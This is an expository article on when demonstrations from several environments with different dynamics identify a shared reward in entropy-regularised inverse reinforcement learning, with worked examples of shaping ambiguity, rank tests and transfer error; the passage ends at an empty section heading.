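# Learning a shared reward from demonstrations given under different dynamics

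## Why demonstrations in one environment leave the reward ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. A learner watches an expert, such as a human driver or the operator of a robot arm, and looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the learner can use it to train a new agent or to predict what the expert would do elsewhere. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, and some of them lead to bad behaviour when the environment changes. One remedy is to collect demonstrations of the same task in several environments that respond differently to the same actions, and to look for a single reward that explains all the demonstrations.

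Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who studied the problem in 2000, had two reasons for recovering the reward rather than just copying the behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. Reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how humans and animals learn, and an engineer could use the recovered reward to build an agent that performs well in the same domain. They also thought that a reward often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation. More recent work emphasises transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that copied behaviour is tied to the conditions in which the learner copied it, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement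 Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from economics. Economists assessing a tax on financial transactions have to know what investors want from trading, because the tax will change how they trade.

### The formal setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and dynamics (also called a transition law), which give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. At every step, the agent in state s takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

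A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect from state s onward. Below, "environment" means the states, the actions and one particular dynamics, without the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best policy given an environment and a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward given an environment and a policy, or samples from one.

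### Why theory assumes a noisy expert

Demonstrations from an expert who never errs reveal little about the reward. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes a single action in each state, so the learner sees which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention two degenerate rewards that always fit. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. A reward that gives any positive amount for the expert's action in each state and nothing for the alternatives also makes the observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rewards that fit as a region bounded by linear inequalities, which the observed policy determines.

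Most of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the expert's choice in state s. It is zero when the expert always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ is the temperature, and a higher temperature means a noisier expert. Write Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] for the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, with the entropy bonus included in V. The optimum then has a closed form:

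V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. As λ shrinks towards zero the expert approaches the deterministic one.

The noise in the expert's choices is useful because it shows how much better one action is than another. For any two actions a and b in the same state, λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). If the temperature λ is 1 and the expert takes a 73% of the time and b 27%, then a is worth about 1 more than b. A deterministic expert who picks a shows only that a is worth at least as much as b. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises every change of reward that leaves a given kind of policy intact. The set of such changes is larger for an optimal expert than for a noisy one.

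This assumption is strong. The learner has to know λ, since doubling both the reward and the temperature produces the same policy. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in this particular way. The results below are therefore best read as a favourable case. If the reward stays ambiguous even when the expert's errors reveal this much about it, it will be at least as ambiguous when they reveal less.

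### What one environment leaves open

Suppose the learner has everything that observation could ever provide: the expert's exact policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. With endless demonstrations this is realistic, because the learner can estimate both the policy and the dynamics by counting. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward remains open even so, and they described exactly how open. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that yields the observed policy and has v as its value function:

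r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

One half of the proof rearranges the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] for Q(s,a) and solving for r gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]. Any reward that explains the policy must therefore have this form, with its own value function V in place of v.

The other half shows that every choice of v gives a reward for which the observed policy π is optimal. For any v, if r is defined by the formula, then r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this for Q(s,a) in the equation for the optimal value, V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), gives v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equation. When γ < 1 the solution is unique, so v is the optimal value function, and the matching optimal policy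 is π.

The observed policy therefore does not restrict v, so one environment leaves as many free numbers as there are states. For example, with ten states and four actions, the reward consists of forty numbers. The policy supplies three independent numbers per state, since the four probabilities must sum to one. That gives thirty in total and leaves ten free.

If two rewards with value functions v₁ and v₂ both fit the demonstrations, they differ by v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], where v = v₁ − v₂. Adding such a term is called potential shaping, and it does not change behaviour because the added rewards telescope. Under any policy, the agent collects in expectation v(s₀) − γv(s₁) at the first step, γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) at the second, and so on, until only v(s₀) is left. Every policy gains this same amount, since no policy can influence the starting state. Rolland and colleagues explain the intuition that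 an agent does not change its plans if somebody inflates its reward today and takes the difference back tomorrow.

The set of all shaping terms for a given dynamics is its shaping subspace. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that its dimension equals the number of states, matching the count above. One of these dimensions corresponds to a constant v, which adds the same number to the reward everywhere and so doesn't change behaviour in any environment. When that constant is the only remaining ambiguity, the demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant, which is the most that behaviour alone can determine. The ambiguity also arises beyond small finite models. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identification results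 to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

### A world with two states

A small example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper shows how bad the ambiguity can be. The world has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Neither the reward nor the next state depends on the expert's action. The expert receives reward 1 in state 1 and reward 0 in state 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 and state 1 with probability 0.25.

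Now take v(0) = −4.5 and v(1) = −6.5. The expected value of v at the next step is 0.75 × (−4.5) + 0.25 × (−6.5) = −5, and discounting turns it into −4.5. The shaping term is therefore:

- in state 0: −4.5 − (−4.5) = 0
- in state 1: −6.5 − (−4.5) = −2

Adding it to the true reward gives 0 in state 0 and 1 − 2 = −1 in state 1, which is the negative of the true reward. An expert who likes state 1 and an expert who dislikes it just as much behave identically in this environment, so we can't tell them apart however many demonstrations we collect in it.

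The actions have no effect in this case, so both experts choose between them with equal probability. At temperature 1, the true reward gives values of about 9.18 and 10.18 in the two states, and the negated reward gives about 4.68 and 3.68. Subtracting the true reward's values from the negated reward's gives exactly −4.5 and −6.5.

Allowing only state-only rewards, which do not depend on the action, is a common way to reduce the ambiguity, but it does not help here because the true reward and its negative are both state-only. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this restriction is enough in a single environment, but those conditions require actions with sufficiently different effects, and in this world the two actions have the same effect.

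This example is extreme, and in most environments the undetectable terms look less alarming. Suppose instead that action 0 always leads to state 0 and action 1 always leads to state 1. With v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1, the term then subtracts 0.9 from the reward for every move into state 1 and adds 1 on the following step. That 1 is worth 0.9 when discounted, so the two changes cancel. The learner still cannot detect the term, but the term no longer turns a liking for state 1 into a dislike.

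### What happens when the dynamics change

The ambiguity does no harm if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. Every reward that fits the demonstrations prescribes the expert's policy there, so an agent trained on any of them in that environment behaves as the expert did. Skalse and colleagues say that computing a good policy for a fixed environment tolerates the ambiguity, but using the reward in a different environment may not.

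In the two-state world, the learner might have recovered the negated reward, which is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the environment where the action decides the next state, an expert with the true reward takes action 1 about 71% of the time at temperature 1, because landing in state 1 is worth 0.9 more. An agent trained on the negated reward takes it about 29% of the time. Starting from either state with equal chance, the expert collects a discounted true reward of about 6.9 and the agent about 3.1. The difference of 3.8 is the transfer error, which is the true reward lost when an agent optimises the learned reward under the new dynamics, and it could not have been predicted from the original demonstrations.

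The learned reward fails under the new dynamics because its shaping term, v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], contains an expectation computed under the old dynamics. That expectation is fixed at −5, but under the new dynamics the expected next v is −4.5 after action 0 and −6.5 after action 1. In general, a shaping term carried from old to new dynamics splits into a proper shaping term for the new dynamics, which is harmless, and a remainder equal to γ times the change in the expectation of v(s′). In the example the remainder is +0.45 for action 0 and −1.35 for action 1. This difference of 1.8 turns a preference of 0.9 for action 1 into a preference of 0.9 against it.

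A change of dynamics exposes the error only if it alters the consequences of one choice relative to another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the probability of moving to state 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.25, again regardless of the action, the shaping subspace stays the same. The expectation of v(s′) drops from −5 to −6 everywhere, so the remainder is a constant −0.9. A constant affects no decision, so the learner gains nothing from the change.

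This ambiguity is consistent with the 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every Markov decision process, whatever its dynamics. Their shaping term depends on the state that the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts when the dynamics change. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot adjust in this way. Letting the learned reward depend on the next state does not remove the ambiguity, because behaviour in one environment depends only on the average reward over next states. Suppose we assign any number to each state and action at which the new dynamics differ from the old. Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward fits the original demonstrations perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment.

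A shaping term that cancels under one dynamics generally does not cancel under another, so demonstrations from a second environment can rule it out. In the two-state world, an expert in the environment where actions decide the next state would take action 1 about 71% of the time, rather than the 29% expected under the negated reward, so one set of demonstrations there is enough to rule that reward out.

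Together, the two environments determine the reward up to a constant, which is the most that behaviour can reveal, but neither is enough on its own. Where the actions have no effect, the undetectable terms are exactly those that depend only on the state. Where the action picks the next state, the undetectable terms have the form v(s) − 0.9 v(a). Such a term is independent of the action only if v(0) = v(1), and it is then a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that two environments fail to identify the reward if shaping it in one and shaping it differently in the other can produce the same result, apart from trivial cases.

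*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that even unlimited feedback of several kinds, not just demonstrations, may leave the reward ambiguous for other environments if it all comes from one. It also gives an example with two environments, where teaching in the first yields a reward that works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

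### From predicting behaviour to identifying rewards

Researchers used data from several environments well before they used it to remove this ambiguity. Nathan Ratliff and colleagues used such data in 2006 to predict behaviour, and any reward that predicts behaviour well is enough for that purpose. Cao and colleagues note that Ratliff's group explicitly did not try to estimate the true reward.

Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert, and they separated two sources of ambiguity. The first is representation, since adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change an optimal expert's behaviour in any environment. They called the second experimental unidentifiability, meaning that the environments tried so far do not distinguish the candidate rewards, and they proved that suitably chosen further environments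 can remove it. Their experts were deterministic and their rewards depended only on the state. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) added a known task-specific reward to the unknown one. The known reward fixes the scale, so only the additive constant remains undetermined.

Cao and colleagues assumed an entropy-regularised expert, which let them drop the restriction to state-only rewards. They showed in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way. This condition was hard to verify as stated, and a year later Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix.

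## Checking whether a set of environments can identify the reward

Suppose again that the learner knows everything except the reward. Any reward that explains the policy in one environment differs from the true reward by a term in that environment's shaping subspace. A reward that explains the policies in two environments therefore differs from the true reward by a term in both shaping subspaces, so the remaining ambiguity is the intersection of these subspaces. The intersection always contains the constants. If it contains nothing else, the two environments identify the reward up to a constant.

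A shaping subspace depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, but not on the reward or the policy. Researchers who know the dynamics can therefore check, before collecting any demonstrations, whether a set of environments is enough to identify the reward.

### From value functions to a matrix test

Cao and colleagues stated the condition in terms of value functions. Take two environments with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and write E₁ and E₂ for expectations under their respective dynamics. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

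w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state s and action a

forces at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ to be constant. The left side is a shaping term for the first environment and the right side is one for the second, so the condition amounts to saying that the two subspaces share only the constants. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies from a value-distinguishing pair either determine the reward up to a constant or have no common explanation at all. In the latter case the experts did not share a reward, or some other assumption of the model is false.

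The definition is awkward to apply because it covers every possible pair of functions. Rolland and colleagues point out that Cao's group did not try to verify it in their experiments. The replacement from Rolland's group requires only the rank of a matrix, which is its number of linearly independent columns.

To derive it, take the formula for all rewards that explain a policy and apply it once in each environment. Both versions must give the same reward:

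λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

The learner knows both policies but neither value function, so we collect the unknowns on the left:

( v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] ) − ( v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] ) = λ log( π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s) )

This gives one linear equation for each state and action. With |S| states, the unknowns are the 2|S| values of v₁ and v₂. For example, ten states and four actions give forty equations in twenty unknowns. Once the learner has solved for v₁, the formula gives the reward.

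The solution is never quite unique. Adding c/(1 − γ₁) to every value of v₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to every value of v₂ raises both brackets by c, and the two changes cancel. This is the familiar freedom to add a constant c to the reward. The best we can hope for is that nothing else cancels, and by standard linear algebra this happens exactly when the matrix of the system has rank 2|S| − 1. Write Tᵢ(a) for the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in environment i, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and I for the identity matrix. The matrix is then:

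```
      [ I − γ₁T₁(a₁)    I − γ₂T₂(a₁) ]
M  =  [ I − γ₁T₁(a₂)    I − γ₂T₂(a₂) ]
      [      ...             ...     ]
```

M has one row of blocks for each action. It omits the minus sign in front of the second bracket because changing the sign of a column does not affect the rank. Rolland and colleagues proved that the rank condition, rank M = 2|S| − 1, is necessary and sufficient, and equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition.

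Even when the test fails, 2|S| − rank M gives the dimension of the intersection, which is the number of parameters that remain free, including the constant.

For three environments, the learner requires the first to agree with the second and also with the third. The matrix then has three columns of blocks, and for every action it contains these two rows:

```
[ I − γ₁T₁(a)    I − γ₂T₂(a)         0        ]
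[ I − γ₁T₁(a)         0         I − γ₃T₃(a)   ]
```

For three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1. Each further environment adds another column of blocks and another set of rows, so for K environments the required rank is K|S| − 1.

Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank condition applies if the expert's entropy bonus is replaced by any other differentiable, strongly convex penalty on the policy. The condition does not cover experts who always take the best action, or who do so except for occasional uniformly random choices, because their behaviour does not show how much better one action is than another. The test also assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy in every state. In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count any change of reward in situations the expert never reaches as a second source of ambiguity, alongside potential shaping.

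### The two-state world with a second dynamics

The two-state world from the previous section is small enough that we can do the test by hand. In the original environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment in which this probability is 0.25 + β when the expert takes action 0 in state 0, and 0.25 otherwise. Here β can be anything from 0 to 0.75. The discount factor is 0.9 in both environments.

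Each entry of M is an entry of the identity matrix minus 0.9 times a transition probability. In state 0 of the original environment, for example, the entries are 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.325 and −0.9 × 0.25 = −0.225. The full matrix is:

| | v₁(0) | v₁(1) | v₂(0) | v₂(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 0, action 0 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 − 0.9β | −0.675 + 0.9β |
| state 1, action 0 | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |
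| state 0, action 1 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| state 1, action 1 | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |

With two states, the required rank is 3. If β = 0, the rows for action 0 are identical to the rows for action 1, so at most two rows are independent. The two rows for action 1 are not multiples of each other, so the rank is exactly 2. Two numbers remain free, as with one environment. This confirms that a fall from 0.75 to 0.25 does not by itself change the shaping subspace.

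Now let β be positive. Subtracting the row for state 0 and action 1 from the row for state 0 and action 0 gives (0, 0, −0.9β, 0.9β). No combination of the two rows for action 1 equals this vector, because a combination has zeros in the first two columns only if both coefficients are zero. The two rows for state 1 are still identical, so the rank is 3 and the environments identify the reward up to a constant.

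At β = 0.5 and temperature 1, an expert with the true reward, who prefers state 1, takes action 0 in state 0 about 36% of the time, while an expert with the negated reward would take it about 65% of the time. As β shrinks, both figures approach 50%. The rank stays at 3 for every positive β, so passing the test does not guarantee a usable answer from limited demonstrations.

### Why two environments are usually enough

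Two environments can be enough to identify the reward, however many states there are. A reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers, where |A| is the number of actions, and each shaping subspace has only |S| dimensions. Setting the constants aside leaves two subspaces of dimension |S| − 1 in a space of dimension |S| × |A| − 1. Two subspaces in general position meet only at zero if their dimensions add up to no more than that of the whole space, which is always true here when there are at least two actions. In the two-state world, both subspaces are lines through the origin of a three-dimensional space, so they meet only at the origin unless they are the same line.

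One environment cannot be enough without further assumptions. There is then nothing to intersect its shaping subspace with, and |S| numbers remain free.

Experiments by Rolland and colleagues agree with this count. They drew random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 for all 100 random seeds. Random dynamics are an easy case because they differ in every respect. Rolland and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on a grid of 100 squares, where the agent moves up, down, left or right. With probability α, a random step to a neighbouring square replaces the intended move. The two environments differed only in α, which was 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, and the rank condition still held.

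The reward in the grid depended on both the square and the action. Moving up carried no penalty, while moving left, down and right carried penalties of 10, 20 and 30. Rolland and colleagues solved the linear system by least squares and recovered this reward up to a constant. They gave the method the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment confirms the algebra but does not measure how many demonstrations a learner would need.

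### When one environment is enough

If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough. Two state-only rewards that both fit the policy differ by a shaping term v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] that does not depend on the action, so every action available in a state must lead to the same expected v. Cao and colleagues proved that one environment identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant functions v have this property. Equivalently, the matrix formed by stacking the differences T(a₁) − T(a) over all other actions a must have rank |S| − 1.

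When moves are deterministic, the condition can be checked by tracing links between states. Two states are linked if the expert can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Linked states must have equal v, since otherwise the expected v would depend on the action. If chains of links connect all the states, v must be constant and the environment is sufficient. *Learning robust rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2018 paper by Fu and colleagues, gave a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues found that it did not state precisely what the actions must be able to do. An environment with a single action can satisfy the linking requirement if its moves are random, but an expert with no choices reveals nothing about the reward.

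A knight on a chessboard shows how the condition can fail. Every move takes the knight to a square of the opposite colour, so no black square is linked to a white one. We can add c to the reward on black squares and subtract c/γ on white squares without changing the knight's behaviour, because the two changes cancel over any pair of consecutive moves that starts on black. If the knight starts on white, the total reward changes by the same amount for every route.

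The state-only assumption is partly testable. The observed policy fits some state-only reward only if a system of linear equations with |S| unknowns has a solution, and for most policies it has none. If there is no solution, the reward depends on actions too, or the expert does not behave as the model assumes. Finding a solution does not prove the assumption, since rewards that depend on the action will also fit the policy.

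A deadline can also replace a second environment. An expert with a fixed number of steps behaves differently near the end than at the start, and each stage gives new information about the same reward. Cao and colleagues show that such demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the learner knows the payoff at the end, the expert can reach all states at some common time, and different action sequences lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits.

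Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with a deadline in which the reward may change over time. Without further assumptions, the reward is much more ambiguous in this setting because the shaping term can differ at every step. They therefore look for a reward that explains the policy with as few changes as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extends each period of constant reward as far as the policy allows, and provably finds the smallest number of changes. The result can be the true reward only if the true reward changes that rarely.

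### Experts with different discount factors

Two environments with the same dynamics can also help identify the reward if the expert's discount factor differs between them. An expert with discount factor 0 considers only the immediate reward, so its choices show how much better one action is than another right now and leave only functions of the state undetermined. A patient expert, with discount factor γ > 0, leaves the terms v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] undetermined. Together, the two experts leave undetermined only the shaping terms that do not depend on the action, which are the same terms that make state-only rewards ambiguous in a single environment.

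Rolland and colleagues prove that, for any pair of different discount factors, experts with those discount factors identify an arbitrary reward exactly when one expert would be enough to identify a state-only reward. This condition held in the 100-square grid at a fixed noise level, so there the learner could vary either the noise or the discount factor to identify the reward.

Cao and colleagues had already tried this numerically with 10 states, 5 actions and random dynamics. They fitted a reward to the policy of an expert with discount factor 0.95, starting from six random guesses. Each fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards were wrong. When they added the policy of an expert with discount factor 0.25, the fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the remaining errors were about ten times smaller.

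Two discount factors are not always enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the choice of action never affects the probability of moving to the third state. With any two different discount factors, the matrix has rank 4, but rank 5 is needed. Adding a third gives a larger matrix with the required rank of 3 × 3 − 1 = 8, so the three together identify the reward.

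### Variables that the expert cannot influence

Adding environments cannot always remove the ambiguity in the reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant if the state contains an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its own current value. This variable may affect everything else in the task and may behave differently in different environments, but the agent cannot affect it. Many tasks include one. The weather is exogenous for a farmer, and the market as a whole is close to exogenous for a small investor.

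A reward for good weather doesn't change what a farmer should do, because the farmer can't affect the weather. Let g(e) be any function of the exogenous variable e, and let v(e) be the expected total discounted g from now on. This total is the same for every policy, and it satisfies v(e) = g(e) + γ E[v(e′)]. Rearranging gives g(e) = v(e) − γ E[v(e′)], so g is a shaping term. The same argument works in every other environment, with a different v if the weather there follows a different pattern. Every function of e therefore lies in every shaping subspace, so if e can take m values, at least m degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined.

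This also explains the failure at β = 0 in the two-state world, where the state is exogenous in both environments, so no expert can reveal a preference for one state over the other. A positive β gives the expert some influence over the state in the second environment, which is enough to reveal the preference. The colour of the knight's square is exogenous too, even though the expert chooses the knight's moves. Adding environments with different rules would help only if those rules sometimes let the knight move to a square of the same colour.

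The result applies only to reward terms that depend on the exogenous variable alone. If the farmer values rain because it waters the crops, the reward depends on the rain and the crops together, and the farmer's choices can reveal it. Errors in the undetectable terms are harmless as long as the variable stays exogenous, because an agent trained on the wrong reward cannot act on them. They become dangerous if someone uses the reward for an agent that can influence the variable.

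### Transfer to one chosen target

Often the learner does not need the reward itself, but only good behaviour in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for this purpose. Suppose two experts act in environments 1 and 2, and the learner wants to train an agent in environment 3. Every reward that explains both experts leads to the right policy in environment 3 exactly when

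rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|

where M₁₂ is the matrix for the two observed environments and M₁₂₃ is the matrix for all three. To see what this means, rewrite it as 2|S| − rank M₁₂ = 3|S| − rank M₁₂₃. The left side counts the numbers that stay free after two experts, and the right side counts those that would stay free after a third expert in the target environment. If the two are equal, demonstrations in the target would add nothing, so the remaining ambiguity must be harmless there. If they differ, some reward explains both experts and still leads to a worse policy in the target.

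The test requires the target's dynamics but no demonstrations from the target. A single environment guarantees little. All shaping subspaces have the same dimension, so one environment's subspace can lie inside the target's only if the two are equal, as they are in the two-state world at β = 0.

Rolland and colleagues tried the condition on a windy version of the grid. At each step, the wind blows in a randomly drawn direction and pushes the agent one extra square. The state consists of the agent's square and the wind direction, which makes 400 states, and the environments differ in how likely each direction is. Because the wind is exogenous, the reward cannot be fully identified. Each additional expert reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and further experts did not reduce it any more. With four or more experts, the recovered reward led to the optimal policy under new wind distributions,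 although it still differed from the true reward by more than a constant.

Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is connected to the number of values the wind can take. This is plausible, because any distribution over four directions is a linear combination of four independent ones. The task's structure also explains why the remaining ambiguity is harmless. This ambiguity includes functions of the wind alone, which the agent cannot influence, and shaping terms built from a v that depends only on the agent's square, which responds to the wind and the action in the same way in every environment. Both kinds of term are harmless as long as the new environment differs only in its wind distribution, but may not be if, for example, the floor becomes slippery.

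A standard model of corporate investment gave a similar result. In each period a firm decides how much to invest given its capital and its productivity, which varies randomly and independently of its decisions. With 20 levels each of capital and productivity there are 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. Rolland and colleagues compared two environments in which the random changes in productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and found a rank of 552. This leaves 248 degrees of freedom, of which functions of productivity account for only 20. Most of the rest arise because capital follows the same law in both environments, so changing the volatility of productivity is a poor way to learn how the firm values capital. A third environment, with a standard deviation of 0.6, nevertheless satisfied the condition for transfer, and the recovered reward predicted the firm's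 behaviour there.

The weaker condition helps only when the environments that matter can be specified in advance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier result that if the possible targets include all small variations of some dynamics, exact transfer to all of them requires identifying the reward up to a constant.

### Restricting the form of the reward

Economists have long studied the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, often without a second environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that their models attribute the apparent randomness of people's choices to circumstances the observer cannot see, rather than to a bonus for randomness. Under the usual assumption about these circumstances, both explanations give the same formula for the choice probabilities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a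 2002 econometrics paper by Magnac and Thesmar, as well as Cao and colleagues, with the result that behaviour identifies the reward only up to shaping.

The economic models are mainly meant to predict the effects of untried policies. The survey's example is Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues used data collected under the high tax to estimate Danish car owners' preferences, then computed what would happen under other tax rates. Because the tax has varied so little, such predictions have to rely heavily on assumptions about the form of people's preferences.

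One such assumption is enough to remove the ambiguity completely. Suppose the learner knows the reward of one action in every state, perhaps because doing nothing has zero reward. For that action, the only unknown in the formula r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] is v, which always has a unique solution. The formula then determines the rewards of all other actions, with no free constant. But if the reward for doing nothing actually varies from state to state, the method still returns a reward that fits the data perfectly, and its predictions for new environments can be wrong.

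A less drastic restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the speed of a car and its distance from the kerb, with unknown weights. A shaping term can then cause ambiguity only if it is itself a weighted sum of the features, which rarely happens when there are few features. Rolland and colleagues test for this by adding d columns for the features to the matrix for two environments and checking its rank. If the features are linearly independent and no weighted sum of them is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d means that the reward is identified exactly. If some weighted sum is constant, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1, and the reward is again determined only up to a constant.

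In the investment model, the true reward is the firm's output plus the value of its remaining capital minus the cost of investment. A learner that knows these three features has to find only their three weights instead of 8,000 reward values. The rank was 803, which equals the required 2 × 400 + 3, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the weights from the same kind of experts whose policies had previously left 248 numbers undetermined. Productivity was still exogenous, but it affected the reward only through output, which also depends on capital and investment. If one of the features had depended on productivity alone, no expert could have revealed its weight.

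Villin and colleagues use features to describe what a learner can infer about the reward from a fixed collection of environments. For each environment, they separate the directions in which changing the feature weights alters the expert's policy from those in which it doesn't. The directions that affect the policy in at least one environment span what they call the joint identifiable subspace. Demonstrations from the collection cannot determine the part of the weights outside this subspace. A learner who wants to transfer the reward only within the collection doesn't need that part, because it doesn't affect the best policy in any of these environments.

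## How different the environments must be when demonstrations are limited

The rank test assumes that each expert's policy is known exactly. A limited number of demonstrations gives only an estimate of each policy, and a wrong reward may fit those estimates about as well as the true one. How easily this happens depends on how much the environments differ, which the rank test does not measure.

### A wrong reward that almost fits

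In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used the two-state world to show the problem. Here β is the amount by which action 0 in state 0 raises the probability of staying there in the second environment. Any positive β passes the rank test. But as β shrinks, the negated reward, which fits the original environment perfectly, comes closer to fitting the second one too.

With β = 0.05 and temperature 1, an expert with the true reward takes action 0 in state 0 of the second environment about 48.8% of the time, while an expert with the negated reward would take it about 51.2% of the time. After n visits to state 0, the observed share of action 0 has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The learner needs roughly 7,500 visits before the expected share under the true reward is two standard errors below 50%. If β is ten times smaller, it needs about a hundred times as many visits.

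Now suppose that a learner with too few demonstrations settles on the negated reward and trains an agent in a third environment. There, state 1 is permanent: once the agent enters it, it stays. In state 0, action 1 leads to state 1 and action 0 leads nowhere. An expert with the true reward takes action 1 about 79% of the time, while the agent takes it about 4% of the time and so spends most of its time in the wrong state. Starting from either state with equal chance, the agent loses about 4.81 compared with the expert. About 3.0 of this is reward and the rest is entropy bonus, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count as part of the total. (The formula they print for the third dynamics does not give 4.81, but the version described here does, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

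### Transfer error and ε-transferability

To state how well a learned reward transfers, write J_P(r, π) for the total discounted reward r, entropy bonus included, that a policy π collects on average under dynamics P. Let π_P(r) be the policy that maximises it. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, the transfer error under P is

J_P(r, π_P(r)) − J_P(r, π_P(r̂))

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call r̂ ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its transfer error is at most ε under every dynamics in the set. Exact transfer (ε = 0) is unrealistic with a finite number of demonstrations.

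The learner cannot compute the transfer error because it doesn't know r. It can, however, estimate how well r̂ explains each expert. The training error in an environment is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy when r̂ is the measure:

J_P(r̂, π_P(r̂)) − J_P(r̂, expert's policy)

For the negated reward in the two-state world, the training error is zero in the original environment and about 0.003 in the second at β = 0.05. The transfer error in the third environment is about 1,600 times larger, so we need to know how much a small training error can grow when the dynamics change.

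### Principal angles

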